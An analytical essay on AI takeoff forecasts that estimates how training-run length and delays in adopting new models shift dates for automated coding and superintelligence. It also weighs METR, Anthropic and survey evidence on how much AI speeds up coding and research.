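Davidson's estimate of 20% depends on training runs getting shorter as research speeds up. Companies have good reason to shorten them. *The longest training run*, a 2022 analysis by Epoch AI, points out that a long run can produce a worse model than one that starts later with better hardware and algorithms. It puts the longest worthwhile run at 3.55 years if only hardware improves, 1.22 years if software improves too, and about two and a half months if investment also rises.

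A simple version of the argument shows how run length should change in a takeoff. Suppose a company's chips stay the same, each training run keeps the algorithms it started with, and software efficiency doubles every d months. A run of T months that ends on a fixed date then produces effective compute proportional to T × 2^(−T/d), which is greatest when T is d / ln 2, or about 1.44 times d. If software efficiency doubles every month, the best run lasts about six weeks. If software improves twice as fast, the best run is half as long, which is the assumption Davidson needs. The calculation only gives the length a company would prefer, and engineering problems might keep its runs longer.

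### When runs have not yet become shorter

Davidson's second approach, a pair of spreadsheets, gives a much larger slowdown. In the spreadsheets, a company has just finished a 100-day training run that used 10^29 FLOP and produced AI that can do all of the company's research. The company uses half of that compute to look for better algorithms and the other half to train the model further. The productivity of its AI workers rises in step with the total effective compute that has gone into the model.

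Progress is slow at first because the company has 100 days of earlier training to improve on. After 60 days its algorithms are four times as efficient, but the model's total effective compute has risen only 1.6-fold. The increase is 2.5-fold after 100 days and 13-fold after 200 days, according to the table in the note (the text gives 100-fold for 200 days). In the other spreadsheet, better algorithms raise the AI workers' productivity immediately. Davidson also repeated the comparison with an initial training run of 30 days. The results are measured in months until software efficiency becomes infinite.

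| Doublings needed to double the pace (N) | No retraining | 100-day initial run | 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if the initial training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under 10 months is unlikely if the first AI to automate research takes three months to train, but much more plausible if companies have already cut their runs to a month or less. He leniently assumes that the company can keep training the same AI. Ege Erdil, one of GATE's developers, made a version in which every new AI is trained from scratch.

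The spreadsheets and the 20% estimate differ because they make different assumptions about the period before full automation. The spreadsheets start with software progress about ten times as fast as in 2025, but with a training run as long as in 2025. That would make sense if the automation of research came as a surprise. If automation is gradual, companies have time to shorten their runs along the way, so retraining slows them down less.

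Recent evidence fits the gradual case better. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been, well before full automation. However, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup so soon. A company equally surprised by its own progress might not have shortened its training runs in time.

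### The AI Futures Project's simulated training run

Since the August 2026 update to the AI Futures Model, a better algorithm improves the company's AI only after a simulated training run has used it (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The work began with the takeoff forecast for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. To study such a plan, forecasters need to know what happens when governments restrict compute. Modeling the training run explicitly helps, because a company with half as many chips needs about twice as long for the same run.

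With both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs, the change leads to what AI Futures Project calls a "somewhat slower takeoff" and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It probably has less effect on slow ones. A five-year takeoff has room for 20 three-month training runs, so waiting for one of them makes little difference. A four-month takeoff has room for only one, so most of its research would have to rely on the AI the company had at the start.

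The training delay should also matter less before the Automated Coder (AC) than after it. Forecasters base their trends on trained models, so the trends already include the usual delay. If software efficiency doubles every ten months, it improves by only about 23% during a three-month training run. At ten times that pace, it improves eightfold, so the algorithms used to train a newly finished model are far behind the best its company has found.

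The AI Futures Project still considers a takeoff of less than a year possible, despite the simulated run. In November 2026, all of its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. One of their simple extrapolations puts the SAR in July 2027, leaving time for at most two consecutive three-month training runs before 2028. Their evidence includes simulations from the existing model, filtered to match METR's estimate of the current speedup. Lifland and colleagues say this model was wrong about how fast AI would accelerate research, and they had not settled on an explanation. The model's estimates of takeoff length are therefore less reliable than its more realistic treatment of training might suggest.

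### Halstead's six-month minimum

The forecasters had overlooked retraining, and Halstead's six-month minimum for the time from AC to Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) allows for other serial steps they may have missed. He chose six months by judgement rather than deriving it from a list of steps.

A lag for each model lengthens every takeoff, while a minimum length changes only takeoffs that would otherwise be shorter than the minimum. Suppose a company trains four models in a row in each of two simulated takeoffs, one lasting 2 months and the other 24. If each model adds a one-month delay and research waits for it, the takeoffs last 6 and 28 months. A six-month minimum also extends the first to 6 months but leaves the second at 24. With eight models, the lag would extend the shorter takeoff to 10 months, while the minimum would still extend it only to 6.

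A lag also delays every milestone before TED-AI, while the minimum changes only the date of TED-AI, after the simulation has finished. Since Halstead applies the minimum in a quarter of cases, the 2-month takeoff becomes 3 months on average.

He also caps the length of takeoff, because he thinks automated hardware research would make takeoffs of over five years quite unlikely. Each simulation is equally likely to have a cap of two years, five years or ten years, or no cap. An eight-year takeoff therefore shrinks to 5.75 years on average. Overall, his adjustments make the fastest takeoffs slower and the slowest ones faster, so they aren't a general allowance for delay.

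### Whether the training delay can stand in for adoption lag

When an improvement needs retraining, the adoption lag follows the training delay. If training takes T months and adoption takes L months, research today benefits from the algorithms the company knew T + L months ago. The total delay can be shorter if engineers arrange permissions and build internal tools while the model is training, but they can't find out what to delegate to it until they have it.

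A forecast that accounts for adoption by lengthening the training delay would miss improvements that need no retraining. Engineers still have to learn to use new scaffolding, for example, and it may change their work more than a better model in a familiar tool would.

The training and adoption delays also shrink for different reasons. In Davidson's first calculation, doubling software efficiency halves the training time, but it doesn't shorten a security review or help a manager decide which experiments to hand over to AI. Unless AI took over the integration work, adoption would limit the acceleration just as fixed-length training runs do.

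Neither Davidson's calculations nor the simulated training run includes the time needed to adopt a new model. Forethought starts when AI has fully automated AI research, so the company has already handed the work over, and any improvement in the AI immediately makes its research more productive. Halstead's minimum leaves little room for adoption, since a two-month lag for each of four successive models would already add up to eight months. Three quarters of his simulations have no minimum.

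## How far the dates move with a lag of months or years

None of the models described so far has an input for adoption lag, so a user cannot set the lag to six months and rerun the forecast. The first five parts below instead estimate its effect by hand from the forecasters' published inputs. These calculations are illustrations that the forecasters have not published or endorsed. The estimated effect depends mostly on how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

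### A lag without feedback

If AI capability follows a fixed schedule, no matter how much AI contributes to research, and a company takes T months to put each new model to use, then every speedup in its research arrives exactly T months late. With a six-month lag, a speedup due in January comes in July.

The research itself falls behind by less than this. If the January model would have doubled the speed of a project, the company has done six months' worth of work by July instead of twelve. At the new speed it makes up the missing six in three months, so the project finishes three months late. As long as the project is still unfinished when the lag ends:

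delay = T × (1 − old speed / new speed)

A lag before AI speeds up research delays the forecast dates by nearly the full length of the lag if the speedup is very large, but only slightly if it is small. AI made software research only about 1.1 times as fast in late 2025, according to the AI Futures Model. A six-month lag in getting that speedup would have caused a delay of a little over two weeks.

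### Lags that are already in the data

A forecast that extrapolates measured uplift already includes a lag. With Kokotajlo's medians in the three-parameter uplift model, uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, so uplift rises from 2x today to 20x at the Automated Coder (AC) in about 21 months. If engineers take six months to get the full benefit of a new model, today's models could support about 3.3x. The best models would be good enough for 20x in about 15 months, and engineers would reach 20x six months later. Adding another six months to the 21-month forecast would count the lag twice.

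Halstead applies the same reasoning to a different obstacle in the AI Futures Project's August update. He thinks the last barrier to AC might be AI's poor judgement or misalignment rather than a lack of technical skill. These problems have already held uplift down, so he says they should be "priced into the uplift trend", but the trend could slow if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill.

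Similarly, the trend includes only the adoption lag that companies have had so far. If that lag grows by six months before AC, the forecast is six months too early.

A shrinking lag can also make a forecast too early. Suppose the lag fell from six months to three over the past year. Engineers caught up on 15 months of model improvement in those 12 months, so a measured doubling time of 5 months corresponds to an underlying one of 6.25 months. If the lag then stays at three months, AC is about 26 months away, rather than the 21 months implied by the measured doubling time.

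### A lag at every AI 2027 milestone

The multipliers in AI 2027's takeoff forecast are for a company that has finished adjusting to its AI, so one can add a lag without counting anything twice.

The inputs come from Kokotajlo and Lifland: 4, 19 and 95 years of human-only research for the steps from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), with multipliers of 5, 25 and 250 at the first three milestones. For a simple version, let the company keep each multiplier until it reaches the next milestone, and assume that AI was already doubling the speed of software progress before the SC. Without a lag, takeoff lasts:

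4/5 + 19/25 + 95/250 = 1.94 years, or about 23 months

If each multiplier takes effect T months after the company reaches the milestone, and the old multiplier applies until then, the steps grow by 0.6T, 0.8T and 0.9T under the delay formula, or 2.3T in total. The table gives the results in months, along with the ASI dates if an SC arrives in March 2027.

| Lag | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total | Date of ASI |
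|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 23 | February 2029 |
| 3 months | 11.4 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 30 | September 2029 |
| 6 months | 13.2 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 37 | April 2030 |
| 12 months | 16.8 | 18.7 | 15.4 | 51 | June 2031 |
| 24 months | 24.0 | 28.3 | 26.2 | 78 | September 2033 |

Takeoff lengthens by more than twice the lag because the company has to wait three times. A single reorganisation adds much less delay. A company that needs a year to adapt to the SC but adopts every later system immediately loses about 7 months, the same as with a three-month lag at every milestone.

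A later lag also delays takeoff more than an earlier one of the same length, because the multiplier jumps further. A company that still works at 25x when it could work at 250x loses 90% of the time it spends waiting. If adoption speeds up so that the lag halves at each milestone, from 12 months to 6 to 3, takeoff lasts 38 months instead of 51.

The formula holds only if the lag is no longer than the step would take at the old multiplier. At twice the normal speed, researchers complete the four years of work between SC and SAR in two years, so the formula works for lags of up to 24 months. With a longer lag, the company reaches the SAR before it has had any benefit from the SC, and each further month of lag adds less to the takeoff. A three-year lag gives a takeoff of 100 months, where the formula would give 106.

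Adoption lag has the largest relative effect on the fastest takeoffs. Smaller gaps take less time to close at the old multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% intervals for the three gaps begin at 1.5, 2.3 and 2.4 years of human research. If all three gaps are that small, takeoff lasts 5 months with no lag, 10 months with a three-month lag and 21 months with a one-year lag. But the interval for the second gap extends to 380 years, which would take 15 years even at 25 times the normal speed, so a lag of a year or two would make little difference.

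All these totals start from a fixed SC date, which a lag would also delay.

### Why the published takeoff is shorter

In the published simulation, the median time from SC to ASI is 13 months, compared with 23 in the simple version without a lag. The simulation is faster because it raises the multiplier gradually between milestones, so halfway from SC to SAR the company is already at 11x, while in the simple version it is still at 5x. With gradually rising multipliers and the same median gaps, the three steps take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, or about 10 in total. The simulation's median is slightly longer because it also draws gaps from distributions with very long upper tails.

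The simple version therefore already contains a delay, since the company gets nothing from improvements between milestones. Adding the lag to the gradual version better shows how it would change a forecast like the published one. Suppose the multiplier at each moment is the one that the AI of three months earlier made possible, and that it stays at 2x for the first three months after the SC. A month-by-month calculation then gives a takeoff of about 22 months instead of 10.

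A three-month lag adds 12 months to the gradual version and 7 months to the version with jumps. It adds more to the gradual version because the company would otherwise benefit from every week's improvement. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right about the gaps and the multipliers but companies need three months to adopt each improvement, their takeoff would be about twice as long.

### A lag inside a feedback loop

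The AI 2027 calculation depends on where the milestones are and what multiplier each one gets. A pure feedback loop shows the effect of a lag without these choices. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of research is proportional to the software efficiency S that the AI had T months ago:

change in S per month = k × S(t − T)

In the long run, S grows exponentially at some rate g. If so, the AI of T months ago is behind today's by a factor of exp(gT), and dividing both sides by S gives:

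g = k × exp(−gT)

With no lag, g is simply k. Take k to be 0.173 a month, so that software efficiency doubles every 4 months when there is no lag. Solving the equation for longer lags gives:

| Lag | Doubling time | Time to become 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 3 months | 5.7 months | 38 months |
| 6 months | 7.2 months | 48 months |
| 12 months | 9.6 months | 63 months |
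| 24 months | 13.6 months | 90 months |

With a three-month lag, the AI in use is about 70% as good as the best available, so research goes at about 70% of its potential speed. The slowdown partly limits itself, because old AI is less out of date when progress is slower. Increasing the lag eightfold, from 3 months to 24, makes the doubling time only 2.4 times as long.

A constant lag delays every speedup by the same amount when there is no feedback, but in a feedback loop the delay keeps growing. The company with a three-month lag is about 12 months behind by the time its software is 100 times as efficient, and about 23 months behind when it is 10,000 times as efficient.

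The lag makes an even larger difference if progress would otherwise accelerate. In the example from Davidson's note on retraining, software efficiency at first doubles every month and becomes infinite after 7.2 months. If the pace instead depends on the AI of three months earlier, and stays at one doubling a month until the first improvements come into use, efficiency has doubled just under nine times after 7.2 months, an improvement of roughly 400-fold. Progress still accelerates, but with a fixed lag of T months, however short, efficiency can't become infinite at a finite date, because the pace at any moment depends on AI that already existed T months earlier.

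Davidson's compute-centric framework is less extreme, because AI provides only part of the research effort for most of takeoff. The toy version of his model, in which the remaining distance x shrinks at a speed of 1/x, gives a rough idea of how a lag would affect it. If crossing the last 80% of the distance takes 12 years without AI, it takes 4.8 years with AI and no lag. When the speed depends on how far AI had come a year earlier, the crossing takes 6.3 years, about 18 months longer. With a two-year lag, it takes 7.3 years. The full model has bottlenecks and investment that the toy version lacks, so these numbers show only the approximate size of the effect.

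### Compared with other uncertain inputs

Adoption lag is one of many unknowns in these forecasts, and some of the others move the dates just as far. The table changes one input of the uplift model at a time, starting from Kokotajlo's medians.

| Change | Months until AC | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | |
| Uplift is 1.4x today instead of 2x | 28 | +7 |
| Uplift is 1.04x today | 44 | +23 |
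| Uplift minus one doubles every 8 months instead of 5 | 34 | +13 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | −6 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32x instead of 20x | 25 | +4 |
| Adoption lag grows by 6 months before AC | 27 | +6 |
| Adoption lag grows by 12 months before AC | 33 | +12 |

In the AI Futures Project's update, Kokotajlo describes 1.04x as something like a lower bound for current uplift, based on a METR study. The 3.5-month doubling time is his corrected figure from the Anthropic surveys.

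A few extra months of lag therefore move the dates about as much as the disagreement over whether uplift is 1.4x or 2x, and an extra year moves them about as much as a doubling time of 8 months instead of 5. Among these changes, only an uplift close to the lower bound moves the dates as much as two extra years of lag.

In this model, a lower starting uplift is equivalent to a longer lag. An engineer at 1.4x is on the same curve as one at 2x, but 6.6 months behind. If uplift is lower than expected, a forecaster can't tell from that number alone whether the models are worse than expected or engineers are slower to adopt them. The date of AC is the same in both cases if the trend continues, but if the cause is slow adoption, the date could move earlier when companies catch up.

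Kokotajlo's other method, which compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario, is about as sensitive. Assuming that events move at 60% of the scenario's pace instead of 75% moves the forecast date for AC about seven months later, from mid-2027 to early 2028. This method also includes past adoption delays, because the pace of real events already reflects them.

A short lag is enough to bring one group's takeoff forecast close to another's. FutureSearch's professional forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from SC to SAR and 1 year for the step from SAR to SIAR, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation has 0.3 years for each. FutureSearch's total is therefore about 19 months, 11 months longer than the simulation's. The FutureSearch forecasters thought human researchers would need 11.5 years for the second step, compared with 19 in the main forecast, so they must have expected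 AI to speed the work up much less. With a three-month lag, the gradual version of the main forecast takes about 17 months for the same two steps, close to FutureSearch's total.

Larger changes have come from revising whole models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Model, gives later dates for full coding automation. It says that the improved modelling behind those dates changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence since AI 2027 did. It also says that Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then. A lag of a few months is small compared with these revisions of several years, but a two-year lag at every AI 2027 milestone is not.

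### What the published sensitivity analyses vary

Davidson and Epoch tested the Full Takeoff Model by moving one parameter at a time from a conservative value to an aggressive one while keeping the others fixed. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy ranks the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The effective FLOP gap between that AI and one that can do a fifth of them.
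3. How much is lost when more researchers work in parallel.
4. How much software improves for a given amount of research.
5. How much easier AI R&D is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the remaining human tasks hold back R&D.
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

Epoch AI calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Adoption lag is not on the list, and the model has no parameter for it. According to Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the output of each time step determines how much automation is available in the next, so the only delay between better AI and its use is the length of one step. This description gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and Davidson's summary gives 2.9, so two published versions of the model differ by about eight months even though neither includes an adoption lag.

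Davidson estimates that help from earlier AI systems brings AGI forward by about six years, so any finite lag should delay it by less than that. A lag only in AI research should delay AGI even less, because the six years also include AI's help with chips and its effect on economic growth. Changing the compute requirement can move the dates further. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. Letting AI think for longer in place of some training brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

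The basic sensitivity analysis that the AI Futures Project published with its December 2025 model doesn't vary an adoption lag, and neither does Kwa's. In the AI Futures Project's analysis, the date of AC depends most on the time horizon trend, specifically how fast horizons are doubling now, whether the doublings get shorter, and what horizon an AC requires. The length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Several other inputs can stretch the time from AC to superintelligence beyond six and a half years, including how much research slows with less compute for experiments and how much it would gain from unlimited coding labour.

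The AI Futures Project's August update comes closest to a published test of delay. It compares takeoff forecasts with and without a simulated training run, using both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs, and shows the effect of the training delay but not of adoption. Halstead tried only one length for his minimum takeoff time, six months, so his work isn't a sensitivity test.

AI 2027's takeoff simulation varies even less. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, so every run uses the same values of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. The wide intervals around their dates reflect uncertainty about how much research separates the milestones, but not about how much or how soon AI speeds it up. Both omissions matter most at the early end of the intervals, where the milestones are close together and a lag of a few months can double the length of takeoff.

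Epoch AI's documentation for GATE describes the results as conditional forecasts that are most useful for the general pattern of automation. Epoch AI warns that the predictions become unreliable for some parameter values, because the program may fail to find the planner's best choice. Anyone who added a lag to GATE would have to check that a change in the dates came from the lag and not from this kind of error.

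Adding a lag to the AI Futures Model would be simpler in principle, because the share of coding tasks that AI does could be made to depend on effective compute from L months ago instead of today's. But the model fits its automation curve to an estimate of current coding uplift, which already reflects the lag. The forecaster would have to refit the curve for each value of L, so that a longer lag implies that today's models are more capable as well as that they are adopted more slowly. Otherwise, simulated uplift would start below the current estimate, and the forecast would count the existing lag twice.

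## What measured speedups say about the conversion and the delay

A forecast that starts from coding uplift needs the uplift's current level and growth rate, and the public evidence on both is weak. The most careful experiments studied open-source programmers, while the evidence from inside the AI companies is mostly staff surveys and counts of code.

### METR's experiments

METR's first randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen developers listed tasks they wanted to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84x. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of this error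 to their inexperience with AI, so the error may be smaller among people who use AI all day.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed over 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, which are uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

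METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be the ones AI would speed up most, so METR thinks the results are probably a lower bound on the speedup. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

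The experiment therefore measures uplift most reliably among people who have adopted AI least. The returning developers also went from a slowdown to a probable speedup, but they had both better models and more practice the second time. The experiment can't separate these two causes, and only the practice would count as adoption.

### What workers report

Surveys avoid task selection, but they depend on how well people can imagine their work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median reported gain in speed was 3x, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

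We should expect a gap of this kind when people change what they work on. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes between uplift on the tasks a person would have done without AI, uplift in the value of all their work, and uplift on the tasks they do now that they have AI. Uplift on current tasks can greatly exceed uplift in value because people take on "Cadillac tasks", which are worth doing only once they take little time. Suppose an interactive dashboard would take 20 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, but is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work. AI makes the researcher 20 times faster at making dashboards but only doubles the value of that hour.

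Even time savings on old tasks can overstate the gain in output. A May post by METR (2026) discusses an estimate, based on chatbot transcripts, that Claude reduces task times by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Under Hulten's theorem, a standard economic approximation, the gain in output is the affected tasks' share of the work times the logarithm of the speedup. With a share of 0.11, that is only about 17%. METR suspects that even this is too high, because people may bring Claude the parts of a task that it does unusually well.

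Respondents to METR's survey put the value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. Uplift minus one therefore doubled about every seven months, somewhat slower than Kokotajlo's median of five months. They expected an uplift of 2.5x by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months after March 2026. This forecast may reflect caution more than insight, but the same people who reported an uplift of 2x did not expect it to keep growing at the same rate.

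METR also has reasons to doubt the level of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know about the earlier perception gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Anthropic's surveys show much faster growth, from 1.25x with Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Mythos Preview about seven months later. But according to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's August update, the first figure came from respondents chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The second came from 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. Heavy users tend to report larger gains, so a broader sample might have given less than 1.25x in 2025, which would make the growth even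 faster. Growth would be slower than the surveys show if the later respondents were more inclined to count work they would never have done by hand.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the later poll asked about output on projects that employees would have worked on anyway. Careful answers to that question should exclude Cadillac tasks, but METR suspects that many respondents instead think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat below 4x.

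The growth rate is also sensitive to small errors in the first survey. If employees overstate the whole multiplier by 20%, rather than just the gain, the true figures are 1.04x and 3.3x, and uplift minus one doubled about every five weeks instead of every two months. An error as large as the one in METR's first trial would reduce the 1.25x to below 1x, leaving no gain from which to start an exponential curve.

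### From merged code to research

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The introduction to the same piece gives the baseline as 2021–2025.) Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

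In his July note, Kwa asks what the figure implies for researcher uplift. The CES formula for combining coding with other work normally gives very different answers depending on the elasticity σ. Kwa's idea is to start from the amount of code produced, M, rather than from the coding uplift g. The two differ because people change how much time they spend coding:

M = g × (coding time with AI / coding time before AI)

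If researchers divide their time in the best way, this becomes:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where U is the researcher uplift. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. For M = 8, he gets:

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
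| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The researcher uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how well extra code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding, so they must have coded extremely fast to produce 8 times as much code, and that frees a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. The results agree partly by luck, because the first-order effect of σ vanishes when the output multiple M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that.

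The calculation is also evidence against the strict form of Amdahl's law. If σ were zero and coding were half of the work, even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code, because any more would be useless.

These results treat every line of code as equally valuable. When Kwa instead assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x. Wordier code would lower the uplift further. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83 for Anthropic's code, which he calls sketchy. If that value is right, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.84x and 2.08x. He doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, since most of the recent growth came after AI was already writing the majority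 of the code.

His colleague Nate Rush is less convinced. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas formula converts that to a researcher uplift of about 1.6x. Kwa considers 2.5x a reasonable central estimate and thinks anything below 2x would need very large effects from wordiness, barely useful code or people coding for enjoyment.

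Kwa's narrow range for the uplift depends on holding the original share of coding time at 50%, a figure he got by asking people what seemed reasonable. He does not vary this share, though he does vary σ, which turns out not to matter. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.9x if the share is 30% and 4.3x if it is 70%. He says he is very uncertain about the share and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

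### Why Anthropic found no doubling

Anthropic wrote in its April system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. At first this seems to contradict both the 4x figure from the survey and the 8x figure for code.

Kwa's explanation is that the system card describes the speed of R&D, which depends on compute as well as labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a researcher uplift of 2.83x makes R&D about 1.8 times as fast, and Rush's 1.6x makes it 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the speed of R&D would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. The survey figure of 4x is harder to reconcile with the system card, because it would make R&D 2.1 times as fast if it applied to all of a researcher's work. Either the employees overestimated their uplift,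 as Anthropic thinks they did, or they were reporting it for a narrower kind of work, or research depends more on compute than Greenblatt's rule implies. Anthropic has not published its method, so readers cannot check which of these explanations it would accept.

The word "sustained" also matters. Anthropic's employees got Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out on 7 April. Even if the model had doubled the pace of research on its first day, it would have been too early to call the doubling sustained. A survey can pick up a change in how people work almost at once, but a change in the pace of AI progress takes longer to become visible.

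### Lags, bottlenecks and code of little value

If people produce much more code with AI but only somewhat more research, they may not have reorganised their work around AI yet, or something else may be holding research back. Some of the extra code may also be worth little. Studying code review is a good way to tell these explanations apart, since Anthropic says human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

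*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes another company with the same problem. Its developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) as in early 2025, with AI writing about 90% of them, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company kept up by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that went through with no human review grew about ninefold.

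The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so people had apparently been doing some reviews that AI could do about as well. To that extent the delay was an adoption lag, although an outsider would probably have called human review a bottleneck beforehand. The company removed part of the delay within about a year and a half of the baseline. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem. When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first review to merging, so that part of the delay still looks like a bottleneck.

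If adoption lags, output should keep growing while the model stays the same. Anthropic's quarterly figures allow a rough check. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the earlier quarter, and they had Mythos Preview for only the last 36 days of the later one. If output had stayed at 2.5 times the baseline until Mythos Preview arrived, it would have had to average almost 11 times the baseline after that to bring the quarter's average up to 5.8. But early in the next quarter it was only 8 times the baseline. So some of the growth probably came before Mythos Preview, as people got more out of models they already had.

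This points to a lag of weeks or a few months. It could easily be at the short end, because output may have risen well above its quarterly average by the end of December. Better models clearly mattered too. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. (A Claude model judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks may have changed.)

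OpenAI's use of compute suggests that adoption there was also far from complete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been 1% or less at the start of the year, when capable coding agents were already available. This is ambiguous evidence for a lag, because OpenAI may have had good reason to run few agents until they improved.

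Other company records would help to separate the explanations. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, with time-tracking software if necessary, as well as how many researchers they employ and what they use their compute for. In Kwa's table, researchers who now spend 17% of their time coding have almost the same uplift as those who spend 83%, but the first group would gain little from even faster coding because the rest of their work is now the bottleneck. If time shares kept shifting for months after each model arrived, that would suggest an adoption lag.

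### AI 2027 as a test

AI 2027 made dated predictions for both capabilities and uplift, so comparing them with events is another way to check whether forecasts leave out a delay. In its August update, the AI Futures Project found that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics included and how they were averaged. AI's effect on the speed of software research was well behind the other measures.

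The AI Futures Project attributes part of this pattern to having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The pattern would also fit forecasters who were about right on capabilities but forgot that companies need time to use them. Lowering the starting estimate can greatly reduce the measured pace. Suppose the scenario had AI adding 10% to the speed of research at the start, with that gain doubling every six months, but the true starting gain was 5%. If the gain then doubles every six months as predicted, it is always six months behind the scenario. After 16 months it has reached the scenario's value for month 10, so the measured pace is about 62%, even though the predicted growth rate was exactly right.

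A constant six-month adoption lag that the scenario left out would produce the same numbers. The grading therefore can't show whether the forecasters misjudged how capable the models of early 2025 were or how fully people were using them. Later grading may distinguish both errors from slower growth. With a fixed six-month shortfall, the pace would rise to about 81% after 32 months, because six months would be a smaller share of the elapsed time. If a bottleneck instead made the gain grow at 62% of the predicted rate, the pace would stay at 62%.

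### How strong the feedback loop is

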